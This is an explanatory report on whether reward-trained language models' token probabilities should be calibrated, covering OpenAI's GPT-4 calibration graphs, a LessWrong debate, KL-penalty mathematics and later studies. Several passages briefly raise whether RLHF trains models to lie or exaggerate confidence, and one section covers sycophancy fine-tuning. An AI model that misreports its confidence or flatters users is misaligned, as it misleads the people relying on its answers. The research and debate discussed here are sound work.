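# Should an aligned language model's probabilities be calibrated?

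## What calibration is, and how the disagreement began

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next and samples its answer from those probabilities. Anyone with access to the probabilities can check them against the facts. If a model gives 70% to each of a thousand answers and about 700 are right, it is calibrated at that level, because its probability matches how often those answers are right.

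Models trained only to predict existing text often do well on this check. Further training to make them helpful often worsens their calibration, and people disagree about whether that is a loss. Some argue that a helpful model chooses what to say, so the probabilities of its words describe that choice and need not match how often its statements are true. Others argue that calibrated uncertainty is part of honesty and that training should preserve it. An early round of this argument took place in March 2023, over two graphs that the AI company OpenAI published about its model GPT-4.

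### Where the probabilities come from

Language models handle text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. At each step, the model's final layer produces a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into token probabilities, which add up to one. Engineers usually work with the logarithm of the probability, or "logprob", because the probability of a long answer is a product of many small numbers, and logarithms turn that product into a sum.

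The first and longest stage of training uses a huge body of existing text. The model assigns probabilities to the next token, the training program looks up which token actually came next, and the model pays a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. This penalty is the log loss. Suppose that in some context the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise. A model that gives "yes" the probability $p$ then pays on average

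$$-0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln (1-p).$$

The expected log loss is 0.61 at $p = 0.7$, 0.76 at 0.9 and 1.39 at 0.99. Exaggerating the probability increases the expected loss, which is lowest at exactly 0.7. A scoring rule is proper if the actual probability gets the best expected score. When the score is a penalty, as with log loss, the rule is called a proper loss. A model that has gone through only this stage is a base model.

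Log loss fits a model's probabilities to text, whether or not the text is true. If most documents repeat a misconception, a model that predicts documents well will give the misconception a high probability. Researchers therefore had to measure base models to learn that they are well calibrated on questions of fact.

Developers then tune the base model, usually in several stages. They may start by training it on example answers written by people, still using next-token prediction with log loss but on a smaller, more select body of text. Next, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the language model further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers of more recent models also reward correct answers that a program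 can check, such as the result of a calculation or code that passes its tests. Both kinds of reward training score the answer the model produces, regardless of the probability the model gave it. This tends to shift probability towards the best-rewarded answers, which is called sharpening. A base model that has gone through any of these stages is a tuned model.

### Measuring calibration

Take a hundred answers, each with a probability attached:

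| Probability given | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |

At 70% the match is exact. At 90% the probabilities are too high. To boil the table down to one number, weight each gap by the share of answers in its row and add up: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.06. This is the expected calibration error, or ECE. In symbols,

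$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ the total, $\text{acc}_b$ the share that were right and $\text{conf}_b$ the average probability. Zero is perfect.

Real probabilities rarely fall on round numbers, so researchers sort them into bins, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and plot the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) did this with practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam, using the probability the model gave to the option it selected. Where GPT-4's probabilities averaged 0.96, its answers were right 93% of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, gave similar probabilities to answers that were right 55% of the time.

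Calibration is different from knowledge. On a test with four options per question, a model that gives 25% to every option has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but it doesn't help anyone choose an answer. A model can also pick the right option nearly every time and still have badly calibrated probabilities, and this case matters more for the rest of this report.

### Three numbers that pass for confidence

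When a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, the final layer might give 0.8 to "Canberra" and 0.2 to "Sydney". These are token probabilities. If the user asks the same question a hundred times and about 80 of the answers are Canberra, then 80% is the frequency over repeated samples. If the user also asks how sure the model is, it may write "Canberra, 95% sure". That 95% is the stated confidence, which the model produces token by token like the rest of its text.

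In this simple case the token probability and the frequency agree, but they can differ for ordinary reasons. One is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, the 80% for Canberra becomes 94%, though the model itself hasn't changed. Wording also matters, because "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are different strings with different token probabilities, while a count of samples can treat them as the same answer. Reasoning increases the difference further. Once a model has written a page of working that ends in 42, the token "42" may have a probability close to one, even if half of all runs would have ended in another number.

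*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) studied calibration at the level of meanings, where different phrasings of one answer count as the same answer. Base models were well calibrated in this sense too, even small ones with a billion parameters or fewer. The paper's theory is that this calibration depends on whether the model can predict, before it starts to write, how its answers would divide between meanings. Step-by-step reasoning can break the calibration, which fits the theory, because it is hard to predict from the question alone what answer the reasoning will reach.

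Stated confidence can differ from the other two numbers. Damien Laird, who blogs about forecasting, gives the example of asking a chatbot how likely it is that a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The most likely output might be the text "90%", with a token probability of 80%. The 90% is a forecast about Mars, while the 80% is the chance that the chatbot gives that answer. Laird notes that the gap can close if the question allows only "true" or "false", because the token probability of "true" can then serve as the forecast.

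### The GPT-4 graphs

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model that was trained to predict the next token and then trained further with RLHF. To compare calibration before and after RLHF, OpenAI used a subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects with four options each. It took the model's probability for each of the letters A, B, C and D from its logprobs, sorted these probabilities into bins, and plotted how often the letters in each bin were correct. Each question therefore contributed four data points, whereas the medical study used only the selected option. The graphs cover only token probabilities, because OpenAI didn't ask the model how sure it was.

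The expected calibration error was 0.007 for the base model, whose points lay close to the diagonal, and 0.074 for the tuned model, about ten times as large. OpenAI wrote in the caption that the "post-training hurts calibration significantly."

The tuned model still answered questions at least as well as the base model, so tuning had not changed the probabilities by erasing knowledge. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI tried, the two models did equally well on average. On TruthfulQA, a test built around attractive falsehoods such as popular sayings, the tuned model did much better.

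The evidence is also narrow: it covers one model and one format, measured only before and after tuning. OpenAI withheld the details of its training method, so readers cannot determine from the graphs which stage of tuning worsened calibration. The graphs also don't cover the long answers people mostly want from a chatbot. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* calls measuring calibration in long-form text an open area of research.

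### The exchange on LessWrong

LessWrong is a forum where many AI safety researchers write. In *GPT-4*, its thread on the release, commenters soon began discussing OpenAI's admission about calibration. One found it "weird and concerning". Another guessed that RLHF was inadvertently training the model to lie. A third saw nothing new, since people on the forum had already described "mode collapse", the tendency of tuned models to keep giving the same few outputs. A fourth gave an early statement of the view that the loss matters, calling the result "a bad sign for alignment in general" and arguing that any reasonable alignment method should leave calibration alone or improve it.

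Paul Christiano, who led the Alignment Research Center and had helped develop RLHF, thought there was little to be alarmed about. (Laird, who had at first taken the graphs to mean that tuning had made GPT-4 a much worse forecaster, credits Christiano's comments with helping to clear up the confusion.) Suppose a model puts 80% on answer A and 20% on answer B. Christiano would want it to say A every time, or better still "probably A", rather than A in 80% of conversations and B in the other 20%. Always answering A would make it right 80% of the time, while mixing the answers would make it right only 68% of the time. A person trying to be helpful also gives their best answer instead of choosing at random between their best and second best.

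The example assumes that a base model's probabilities and a tuned model's probabilities represent different things. A base model is a predictor, and its output is a distribution over what comes next in a text. With the right prompt, one can read that as a distribution over answers, or at least, Christiano added, over the answers that would appear on the internet. A tuned model's output is a distribution over what to say, trained to earn high ratings. In reinforcement learning terms, the tuned model is a policy, and one should expect a good policy to put all its probability on the best response. Christiano acknowledged that this is worse in some contexts. If you want an explicit probability, asking the tuned model for one will probably work less well than reading it off the base model.

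The size of OpenAI's number fits this account rather well. In the extreme case, a model puts all its probability on one letter and is right 86% of the time, which is GPT-4's published score on the full MMLU. The chosen letter then has a gap of 0.14 between its probability of 1 and how often it is right. The other three letters have probability 0, but one of them is right in the remaining 14% of questions, so the gap for each is just under 0.05. The average over all four letters is 0.07, and OpenAI measured 0.074. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the tuned model's probabilities were not all 0 or 1, OpenAI used only a subset of the questions, and other distortions could add up to the same total. Still, the calculation shows that the error can rise tenfold without the model getting any worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

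One commenter still found it curious that RLHF did not seem to reduce to a proper loss on factual questions, and thought it would probably be better if it did, at least where the prompt strictly asks for a yes or a no. The reply, which continues Christiano's line, concedes that RLHF probably does not amount to a proper scoring rule, even when the model has to put a number on its uncertainty, because a reward model learned from human preferences is bad at fine quantitative trade-offs. But the reply holds that this has nothing to do with the graph. A tuned model that has to say yes or no will always give the more likely answer, and that shows up as bad calibration. For most agents, the probability of saying yes and the probability they assign to yes being true are different quantities, and base models are unusual in that the two are the same.

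The commenter then argued more precisely that an agent says yes when yes is the best thing to say, which differs from yes being correct only if something besides the facts helps decide what is best. In a plain yes-or-no question, nothing else should. So if the probability that yes is the best answer differs from the probability that yes is correct, either someone has elicited the probability badly or the training objective has failed to reward factual answers. The commenter added that it is not obvious the difference does any harm, since one might recover calibrated probabilities by asking for them, but that a direct incentive for the logits to be well calibrated "seems like a nice property to have".

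I think is not a phrase this argument needs to lean on; its weak step is easy to find.

A reward of one point for each correct answer depends only on the facts, but a model still maximizes it by always giving the likelier answer. For the two probabilities to match, the reward would have to score the probability itself, as log loss does. The commenter's wish for a proper loss is coherent, but making the reward purely factual does not provide one.

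Another reader thought the graphs showed stated confidence. They took OpenAI to have asked GPT-4 for an answer and then for the chance that the answer was right, and the tuned model to have exaggerated because exaggeration earned it higher ratings. That would be a much more serious finding, close to trained deception. Someone replied that "calibration", without further explanation, almost always refers to the logits. They said they had no inside information, but expected base and tuned models to do about equally badly if asked to express their uncertainty, and thought careful human feedback might make the tuned one modestly better. OpenAI described the horizontal axis as logprobs, so the graphs did not measure stated confidence, and the replier's guess about it remains untested.

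A commenter asked why, if tuning simply concentrates probability on the best answer, the tuned model's calibration was so much better between 10% and 40% than between 60% and 90%. One possible explanation is that sharpening moves probability from unlikely options to likely ones, so probabilities at some level in between hardly change. With four options, that level could well be below 50%. This explanation is a conjecture about the shape of a single graph.

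Outside the thread, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #4*, treated the loss of calibration as a practical problem. He imagined an interface that colours each claim by the model's confidence in it, so that users know when to check. Since the base model was better calibrated and the tuned model gave better answers, he suggested letting the tuned model propose answers and the base model estimate how likely each is to be correct. He also thought the tuned model's curve looked like human miscalibration, with its rough categories of "highly unlikely", "plausible" and "probably", and predicted that RLHF would introduce other human biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Christiano's argument does not count against the proposed interface, because a user may be glad that the model always says A and still want to know that its probability for A was 80%.

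People continued to confuse token probabilities with stated confidence. Later in 2023, a LessWrong discussion, *are language models good at making predictions*, took up a study comparing GPT-4's forecasts of real events with those of a crowd of people. GPT-4's average Brier score (the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) was 0.20, against the crowd's 0.07. Gwern Branwen brought up the GPT-4 calibration result and remarked that the forecasts looked "mealy-mouthed", with a hump at 60%. But the March 2023 graphs cannot by themselves explain that hump, because GPT-4 gave these probabilities as answers, and sharpening a distribution makes it more confident, while a hump at 60% shows caution.

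In 2025, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* provided better evidence on the cause by comparing three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version tuned on example answers, and a version tuned further with direct preference optimization. That method trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The base model and the one tuned on examples, both trained with a proper loss, were better calibrated. The one tuned on preferences, whose loss is not proper, was significantly miscalibrated. The comparison covers only one small lineage and a different method from GPT-4's, but it separates the training stages that OpenAI's graphs had combined, and it supports the commenter who had pointed to the missing proper loss.

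Christiano could accept that diagnosis without changing his mind, because he had already conceded that RLHF is probably not a proper scoring rule. He and the commenter did not settle whether a model should give each answer with a probability equal to the chance that the answer is right, or whether it may give its best answer every time, provided it can tell people who ask how likely that answer is to be wrong.

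## How reward training turns a forecast into a choice

If a calibrated base model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3, then across all the questions where it divides its probability this way, the favoured answer is right 70% of the time. If developers then train the model further, giving one point for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, the reward pushes the 0.7 towards 1. How far the probability moves, and whether anyone can work back to 0.7 afterwards, depends mostly on how strongly the training penalizes changes from the base model.

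### Log loss and accuracy

If the model gives A probability $p$, the slope of its expected log loss is $-0.7/p + 0.3/(1-p)$. This is zero only at $p = 0.7$, where the loss is lowest.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses this to explain why base models are calibrated. A model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of its top answer whenever that probability is 70%. The paper proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. It then assumes, plausibly but without a full proof, that training on log loss leaves no such easy improvements to be made. The paper's more than 650 evaluations, on models of up to 72 billion parameters, largely supported this.

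The expected reward for correct answers has a different shape. A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, so the model's expected accuracy is

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.$$

The model is right 58% of the time if it samples A and B in the proportions 70 to 30, and 70% of the time if it always says A. Its accuracy rises linearly with $p$, the probability that it says A, so there is no reason for reward training to stop at $p = 0.7$.

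A correctness reward is therefore not a proper scoring rule. Its best policy is the same whether a model is 51% or 99% sure of A, so the policy does not show how sure the model was. This supports the respondent in the 2023 exchange, who held that a tuned model forced to say yes or no would give the likelier answer every time. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) states that calibration "does not emerge from a correctness reward", so developers have to train for it.

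Once $p$ passes 0.7, the two objectives conflict. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. If a model is overconfident, and its confidence tends to be higher on right answers, then the direction of training that most improves accuracy also worsens calibration. They also argue that any optimal policy under a correctness reward puts all its probability on a single response. This is true when there is one best answer, as in the example, but if a question has several correct responses, a policy can spread its probability over them in any proportions and still earn the full reward.

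### What the KL penalty changes

Developers have often limited how far reward training can move a model by adding a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far the tuned distribution $\pi$ has moved from the starting distribution $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Training then maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this quantity, where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. An appendix to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to one, differentiate with respect to $\pi(y)$, and set the result to zero:

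$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\ln \pi(y)$ gives $\ln \pi_0(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials,

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

So the best policy is the starting distribution, with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

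In the example, let each answer's reward be its chance of being right, so that $r(A) = 0.7$ and $r(B) = 0.3$. The original odds of A against B are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Training multiplies them by $e^{0.4/\beta}$.

| Penalty weight β | Probability of A | Answers right | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.70 | 58% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 61% | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.945 | 68% | 0.91 |
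| 0.1 | 0.992 | 69.7% | 1.46 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 1 | 70% | infinite |

The respondent's "every time" is an exaggeration when the penalty is heavy, since B still makes up 22% of the model's answers at β = 1. At β = 0.1, "every time" is nearly accurate.

The penalty for change offers little protection because it averages over the answers the tuned model gives, and A was already likely. Moving from 0.7 to 1 adds only $\ln(1/0.7)$, or 0.36, to the KL. At β = 0.1, this is a penalty of 0.036, which is smaller than the 0.12 gain in accuracy. Log loss averages over the answers that turn out to be right, so the same move makes it infinite, because B is right in 30% of cases and the model now gives it zero probability.

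*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer with some probability at the start keeps some at the optimum. That is correct, but it guarantees little about calibration. At β = 0.1, B keeps a probability of 0.008 even though it is right 30% of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the balance better. Maximizing expected reward pushes the model towards a single answer, and the penalty only opposes that push, so the result depends on how carefully developers tune the penalty.

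Many developers now leave the penalty out, according to *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026), which also omits it in its own experiments. Those experiments used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method that samples several answers to each question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. GRPO also limits how far each update can move the model from its previous version. This slows the drift, but it doesn't keep the model close to its starting point over many updates.

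In that case, training for longer has an effect similar to lowering β. Suppose, as an idealization, that each update multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{\eta r(y)}$ and rescales. After $n$ updates the result is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{n\eta r(y)}$, the same formula with β equal to $1/(n\eta)$. Forty updates with $\eta = 0.25$ raise the 0.7 to 0.992, just as β = 0.1 does, and further updates bring it closer to 1. Real training is messier, but the calculation suggests why two models tuned with the same reward can end up with very different calibration.

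### Where a reward of 0.7 comes from

An answer checker gives A a reward of either 1 or 0 on any particular question. The 0.7 is A's average reward over questions that the model cannot tell apart, for which it has to use the same probabilities. The objective is linear in reward, so only this average affects the best policy.

If the model meets the same question often enough in training to learn its answer, the average no longer applies. If A is correct, the rewards for that question are 1 for A and 0 for B, and the formula gives A a probability of 0.86 at β = 1 and 0.99998 at β = 0.1. These probabilities are not miscalibrated, because the model has learned the right answer, and log loss would also push A's probability towards 1. Training does harm when it also makes the model nearly certain on new questions, where its favoured answer is still right only 70% of the time.

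A reward model can make $r$ an expectation even for a single question, because it scores answers whose quality is uncertain. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) analyses the ideal case, in which the score equals the probability that the answer is acceptable, and obtains the same exponential formula. It then adds a spurious component, a feature that raters reward although it is unrelated to quality. A smaller β amplifies this component along with the genuine one. Suppose B sounds more agreeable and scores 0.1 higher than A. At β = 0.1, the odds of A fall from 2.33 to 0.86, which lowers its probability to 0.46 and makes B the more likely answer, although B was originally less likely.

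### Working back to the original probability

When β is positive, someone who knows the rewards can recover the original probabilities from the tuned ones by dividing out the rewards' effect. At β = 0.2, the tuned odds of A against B are 17.2. The reward multiplied the original odds by $e^2$, or about 7.39, so dividing by this factor gives odds of 2.33, which correspond to the original probability of 0.7 for A.

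Recovering the original probability gets harder as β shrinks, because any error in the estimated rewards is divided by β before it enters the exponent. If the estimated difference between the two rewards is off by up to 0.05, the recovered probability could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.79 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 it could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.997, a range too wide to be useful. The method also assumes that training reached the exact optimum. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives B about once in 7,000 answers, so training would rarely produce a B, and its final probability would depend heavily on chance. With no penalty, original probabilities of 0.55, 0.7 and 0.95 all become 1, so the original value can't be recovered.

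In practice, few people outside the developer know the rewards. They would have to settle for a cruder tool, the temperature. Sampling at temperature $T$ divides the logarithm of the odds by $T$, so a temperature above one flattens an overconfident distribution. But the reward training added $(r(A)-r(B))/\beta$ to the logarithm of the odds, and undoing an addition by division works only if the right divisor happens to be the same for every question. Here it isn't. If the model starts with a probability $q$ for A, and each reward is the chance of being right, the temperature that restores $q$ exactly is

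$$T = 1 + \frac{2q-1}{\beta \ln\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

The table applies this at β = 0.1. Its last column shows the result of using one temperature everywhere, the one that is right for 0.7.

| Original probability of A | After training | Temperature needed | Result at T = 5.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.77 | 6.0 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.992 | 5.7 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.9994 | 5.3 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.99999 | 4.1 | 0.89 |

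A single temperature would undo the change exactly if each answer's reward were a multiple of the logarithm of its original probability. When the reward equals the probability itself, a single temperature leaves modest errors. A temperature of 5.7 removes nearly all the distortion in the middle of the probability range but leaves the model somewhat underconfident at the top.

This fits an early result from the AI company Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that their large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions that listed the options with letters. As a quick experiment, they also tested a model that had gone through RLHF to make it helpful and harmless. It looked very miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. In the example, if β were about 0.31, a temperature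 of 2.5 would restore an original probability of 0.7 exactly and return an original 0.95 as 0.91. An error of that size is easy to miss on a calibration graph. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's reward was a model of human preferences and not a score for correctness. The experiment does establish that this model's tuning had mostly sharpened its probabilities, leaving the information in them intact. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature could not repair.

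One such distortion is the shift toward the agreeable answer B above. Temperature never changes which of two answers is more likely, so once training has made B more likely than A, no temperature can reverse that.

More flexible corrections exist, but there is little evidence on how well they work. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with a reward for sycophantic answers. It then tried to repair the calibration with matrix scaling, which mixes and shifts the scores of all the options, whereas a temperature only divides them by one number. This cut the expected calibration error by 40% to 64%, to 0.042 for the sycophantic model and 0.037 for the comparison model. The paper concludes that such rescaling cannot fully undo the damage to calibration. But the experiment is a weak test of this, because the sycophantic training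 had raised the error by only 0.006, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

### What training does to real models

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured how tuning changes text prediction in general, not just question answering. It compared base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with tuned versions of the same models. When the tuned models continued their own text, their top token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. This extreme confidence did not extend to text written by people, where the tuned models spread probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did.

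The tuned models were also worse than the base models at predicting text, including web pages, scientific papers and the kind of chat data that their tuning had targeted. They still did worse after Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model further on the text they were to predict. Overly sharp probabilities don't fully explain the gap, because the base models also did better on a version of the test that counts only how many wrong tokens a model ranks above the right one. Changing the temperature doesn't change that ranking, so it could not fully reverse the effects of tuning in these models.

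Li and colleagues offer an explanation other than the direct effect of rewarding correct answers. They argue that to write a long, coherent answer, a model must be able to predict what it will write later, and that the easiest way to do this is to make its own text more predictable. Across 100 answers to the same prompt, the tuned models tended to reuse the same long phrases in the same order, with varied text between them. On average, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60% of the answers. Li and colleagues suspect that some trade-off between predicting and acting is unavoidable for a model of fixed capacity, but their experiments cover only a few model families and do not prove it.

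These models are old, and developers have since turned to rewards for answers that a program can check. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, using GRPO on mathematics problems, and tested it on a 2024 competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and confidence varied less from one answer to the next. They measured overconfidence with a version of the calibration error that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, because the ordinary error can fall just from a model getting better at mathematics. This overconfidence error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The straight line predicts a rise, but the model was already badly overconfident before this run, so most of the error came from somewhere else.

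The results of Yaldiz and colleagues show why the ordinary error can mislead. They took Qwen3 models of three sizes and trained each either on 500 labelled examples with log loss or on the same examples with GRPO. These are the figures for the largest model on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge:

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 80.5% | 16.8 points |
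| Log loss on labelled answers | 81.3% | 6.0 points |
| GRPO | 83.8% | 14.8 points |

On these figures, GRPO reduced calibration error slightly because the model got more questions right, while most of its probabilities stayed close to one. A model that is always 100% confident has a calibration error equal to its error rate. After GRPO, the model's error rate was 16.2% and its calibration error was 14.8 points, nearly as high as if it had always been 100% confident.

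The comparison between the two methods is not clean, because the GRPO model reasoned step by step before choosing, whereas the model trained with log loss answered at once. Yaldiz and colleagues measured the probability of the final answer token, which after step-by-step reasoning mostly repeats a decision already made. They sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models and found no reasoning that led to a lower probability for the final token, so reinforcement learning had no calibrated examples to reward. This makes it hard to read confidence off the last token, but that token's probability is not the $\pi(A)$ in the formula. Estimating $\pi(A)$ would require sampling many complete responses.

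In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested five open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families on seven tasks. The average calibration error ranged from 0.11 to 0.26. They also measured how often a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the averages ranged from 0.75 to 0.81. So the confidence scores still separated right from wrong fairly well, even where their values were far off. Typically, confidence was near zero where accuracy was low and jumped to near one as soon as accuracy passed some threshold. The formula produces the same pattern. At β = 0.1, it lowers an original probability of 0.4 to 0.08 and raises one of 0.6 to 0.92.

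Xie and colleagues attribute the pattern to reinforcement learning, which is usually the last stage of training, but a survey of finished models cannot isolate the cause. GLM-4 is an exception in their own table. It had errors of only 0.016 to 0.037 on three of the four tasks with fixed options, though it did much worse on trivia, so the final stages of its training left those probabilities nearly intact. The training runs by Ma and colleagues and Yaldiz and colleagues used models of at most eight billion parameters, so they can't show how much the far larger runs behind leading commercial models change a model's probabilities.

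### A policy or a distribution

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula for the KL penalty has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence. The base model supplies the prior $\pi_0(y)$, the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the tuned model approximates the posterior. On this view, the penalty turns the search for the single best output into an update of everything the base model has learned, so it isn't a technical fix to keep training stable.

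Korbak and colleagues object to treating a language model as a policy. Training one to always choose the best action makes its distribution collapse, even if the reward is perfect and training explores every possible output. For example, a model that earned one point for any text containing the word "Paris" ended up mentioning Paris over and over, though the extra mentions earned nothing. A language model represents a distribution over texts, and plain reward maximization gives that distribution no value. Korbak and colleagues prefer to first decide what distribution the model should have and then find a good way to approximate it.

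Training with a KL penalty can produce narrow output even when the penalty defines a varied target, if the model is too limited to match that target. When valid text earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the formula for the target keeps all the valid texts in their original proportions, however small β is. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this kind of training on toy models that choose each token based only on the previous one. From all eight random starting points, nearly all the output became valid, but its variety shrank towards zero and it moved away from the target distribution. Toy models of the same kind could have stayed much closer to the target, but they would have produced far more invalid text.

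The Bayesian reading is less useful for calibration than it seems, because a posterior is only as meaningful as its evidence. In one easily interpreted case, we sample answers from the base model, check each one, and keep only those that are correct. A is sampled and kept with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so A makes up 84% of the kept answers. The formula gives the same result if β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the chance of being right. This 84% is the conditional probability that a kept answer is A, while the probability that A is correct is still 70%. Lowering β to 0.1 with the same reward amounts to counting the same evidence ten times, and it raises A's share to 99.99%.

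## The argument that calibration was never owed

Christiano's side of the 2023 exchange now has a formal defence. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, argue that researchers want three different things from a model's probabilities and often measure one while expecting another. *Express Your Doubts*, a revised version published as a position paper at ICML 2026, argues that people should stop treating a model's logprobs as the probabilities of events. If that is right, nobody should have expected the tuned GPT-4's token probabilities to be calibrated.

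### Three distributions and a coin

Wagner and Abend give the example of a coin that lands heads more than half the time. If it lands heads 60% of the time, what probability should a model give to the word "heads"?

If the model's job is to continue text as people would, its probability for heads should depend on what people write. Language models lean towards heads even when the prompt describes a fair coin, which Wagner and Abend attribute to "heads" being the more common word in the training data. So the completion distribution of a model that predicts text perfectly might give heads 75%. If the job is to represent the coin, the model should give the event distribution, in which heads has a probability of 60%. If someone asks the model to call an unseen toss and cares only whether the call is right, it should say heads every time. Wagner and Abend call this task response prediction, though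 in reinforcement learning it would be the job of a policy.

| Distribution | Probability of "heads" | Calls right |
|---|---|---|
| Completion: how people continue the text | 75% | 55% |
| Event: how the coin lands | 60% | 52% |
| Response: the best thing to say | 100% | 60% |

The event distribution has the worst record at calling tosses, even though it is the only one that describes the coin correctly.

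Pretraining targets the completion distribution, reward training targets the response distribution, and no standard stage directly targets the event distribution. A base model's probabilities would match events if its training text consisted entirely of faithful reports, but people don't write that way. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

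### What the speaker knows and wants

To work out when the distributions coincide, Wagner and Abend treat each text as the work of an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions, a scheme they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Beliefs are what the agent knows, desires are its general goals, and intentions are the specific plans that follow from the two. In their simplified version, a desire is a rule for turning beliefs into words, such as "report what you saw" or "name the likelier side". The prompt gives clues about which rule the writer is following, and an ideal language model averages over the possibilities:

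$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_f p(f)\,\mathbb{1}\{f(x) = y\}.$$

Here $x$ is the situation, $p(f)$ is the probability, given the prompt, that the writer follows rule $f$, and the last factor is 1 if that rule produces the answer $y$ and 0 otherwise.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a writer who sees each toss always reports it faithfully, the word "heads" will appear in about 60% of the reports. A model that predicts this text well therefore also gives the right probability that the coin landed heads. The word's probability no longer matches the coin's if the writer lies, misperceives the outcome or leaves out what seems obvious.

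A writer who has not seen the coin has to guess, and one who knows its bias and wants to be right will guess heads every time. The formula then no longer measures the coin's bias. If nine writers in ten say heads and the tenth says tails, an ideal model gives heads a probability of 90%, whether the coin lands heads 60% or 80% of the time.

A guesser's probability of saying heads equals the coin's probability of landing heads when the guesser's belief about the coin is correct and the guesser samples in proportion to that belief. Otherwise, the two match only if errors happen to cancel. Someone who wrongly believes the coin lands heads 75% of the time, and samples accordingly, says heads too often. Someone who knows the true figure but always names the more likely side says heads every time. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, sampling gives the right answer 52% of the time, while always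 saying heads gives it 60% of the time, so Wagner and Abend do not think a rational speaker would sample. They note that real people add some randomness to their guesses, a habit known as probability matching, so guesses in the training text may be less lopsided than the theory assumes.

None of this depends on reward training. If the text that follows a certain kind of question consists of best guesses, training on log loss alone will lead a model to put nearly all its probability on the answer thought most likely.

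### Why overconfidence becomes a category error

Wagner and Abend consider it a category error for calibration studies to call a model's token probabilities overconfident, because those probabilities describe what the model will output and the studies compare them with what is true. In the same way, a person who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is 60% carries it on 100% of those days, but that doesn't make them overconfident about rain.

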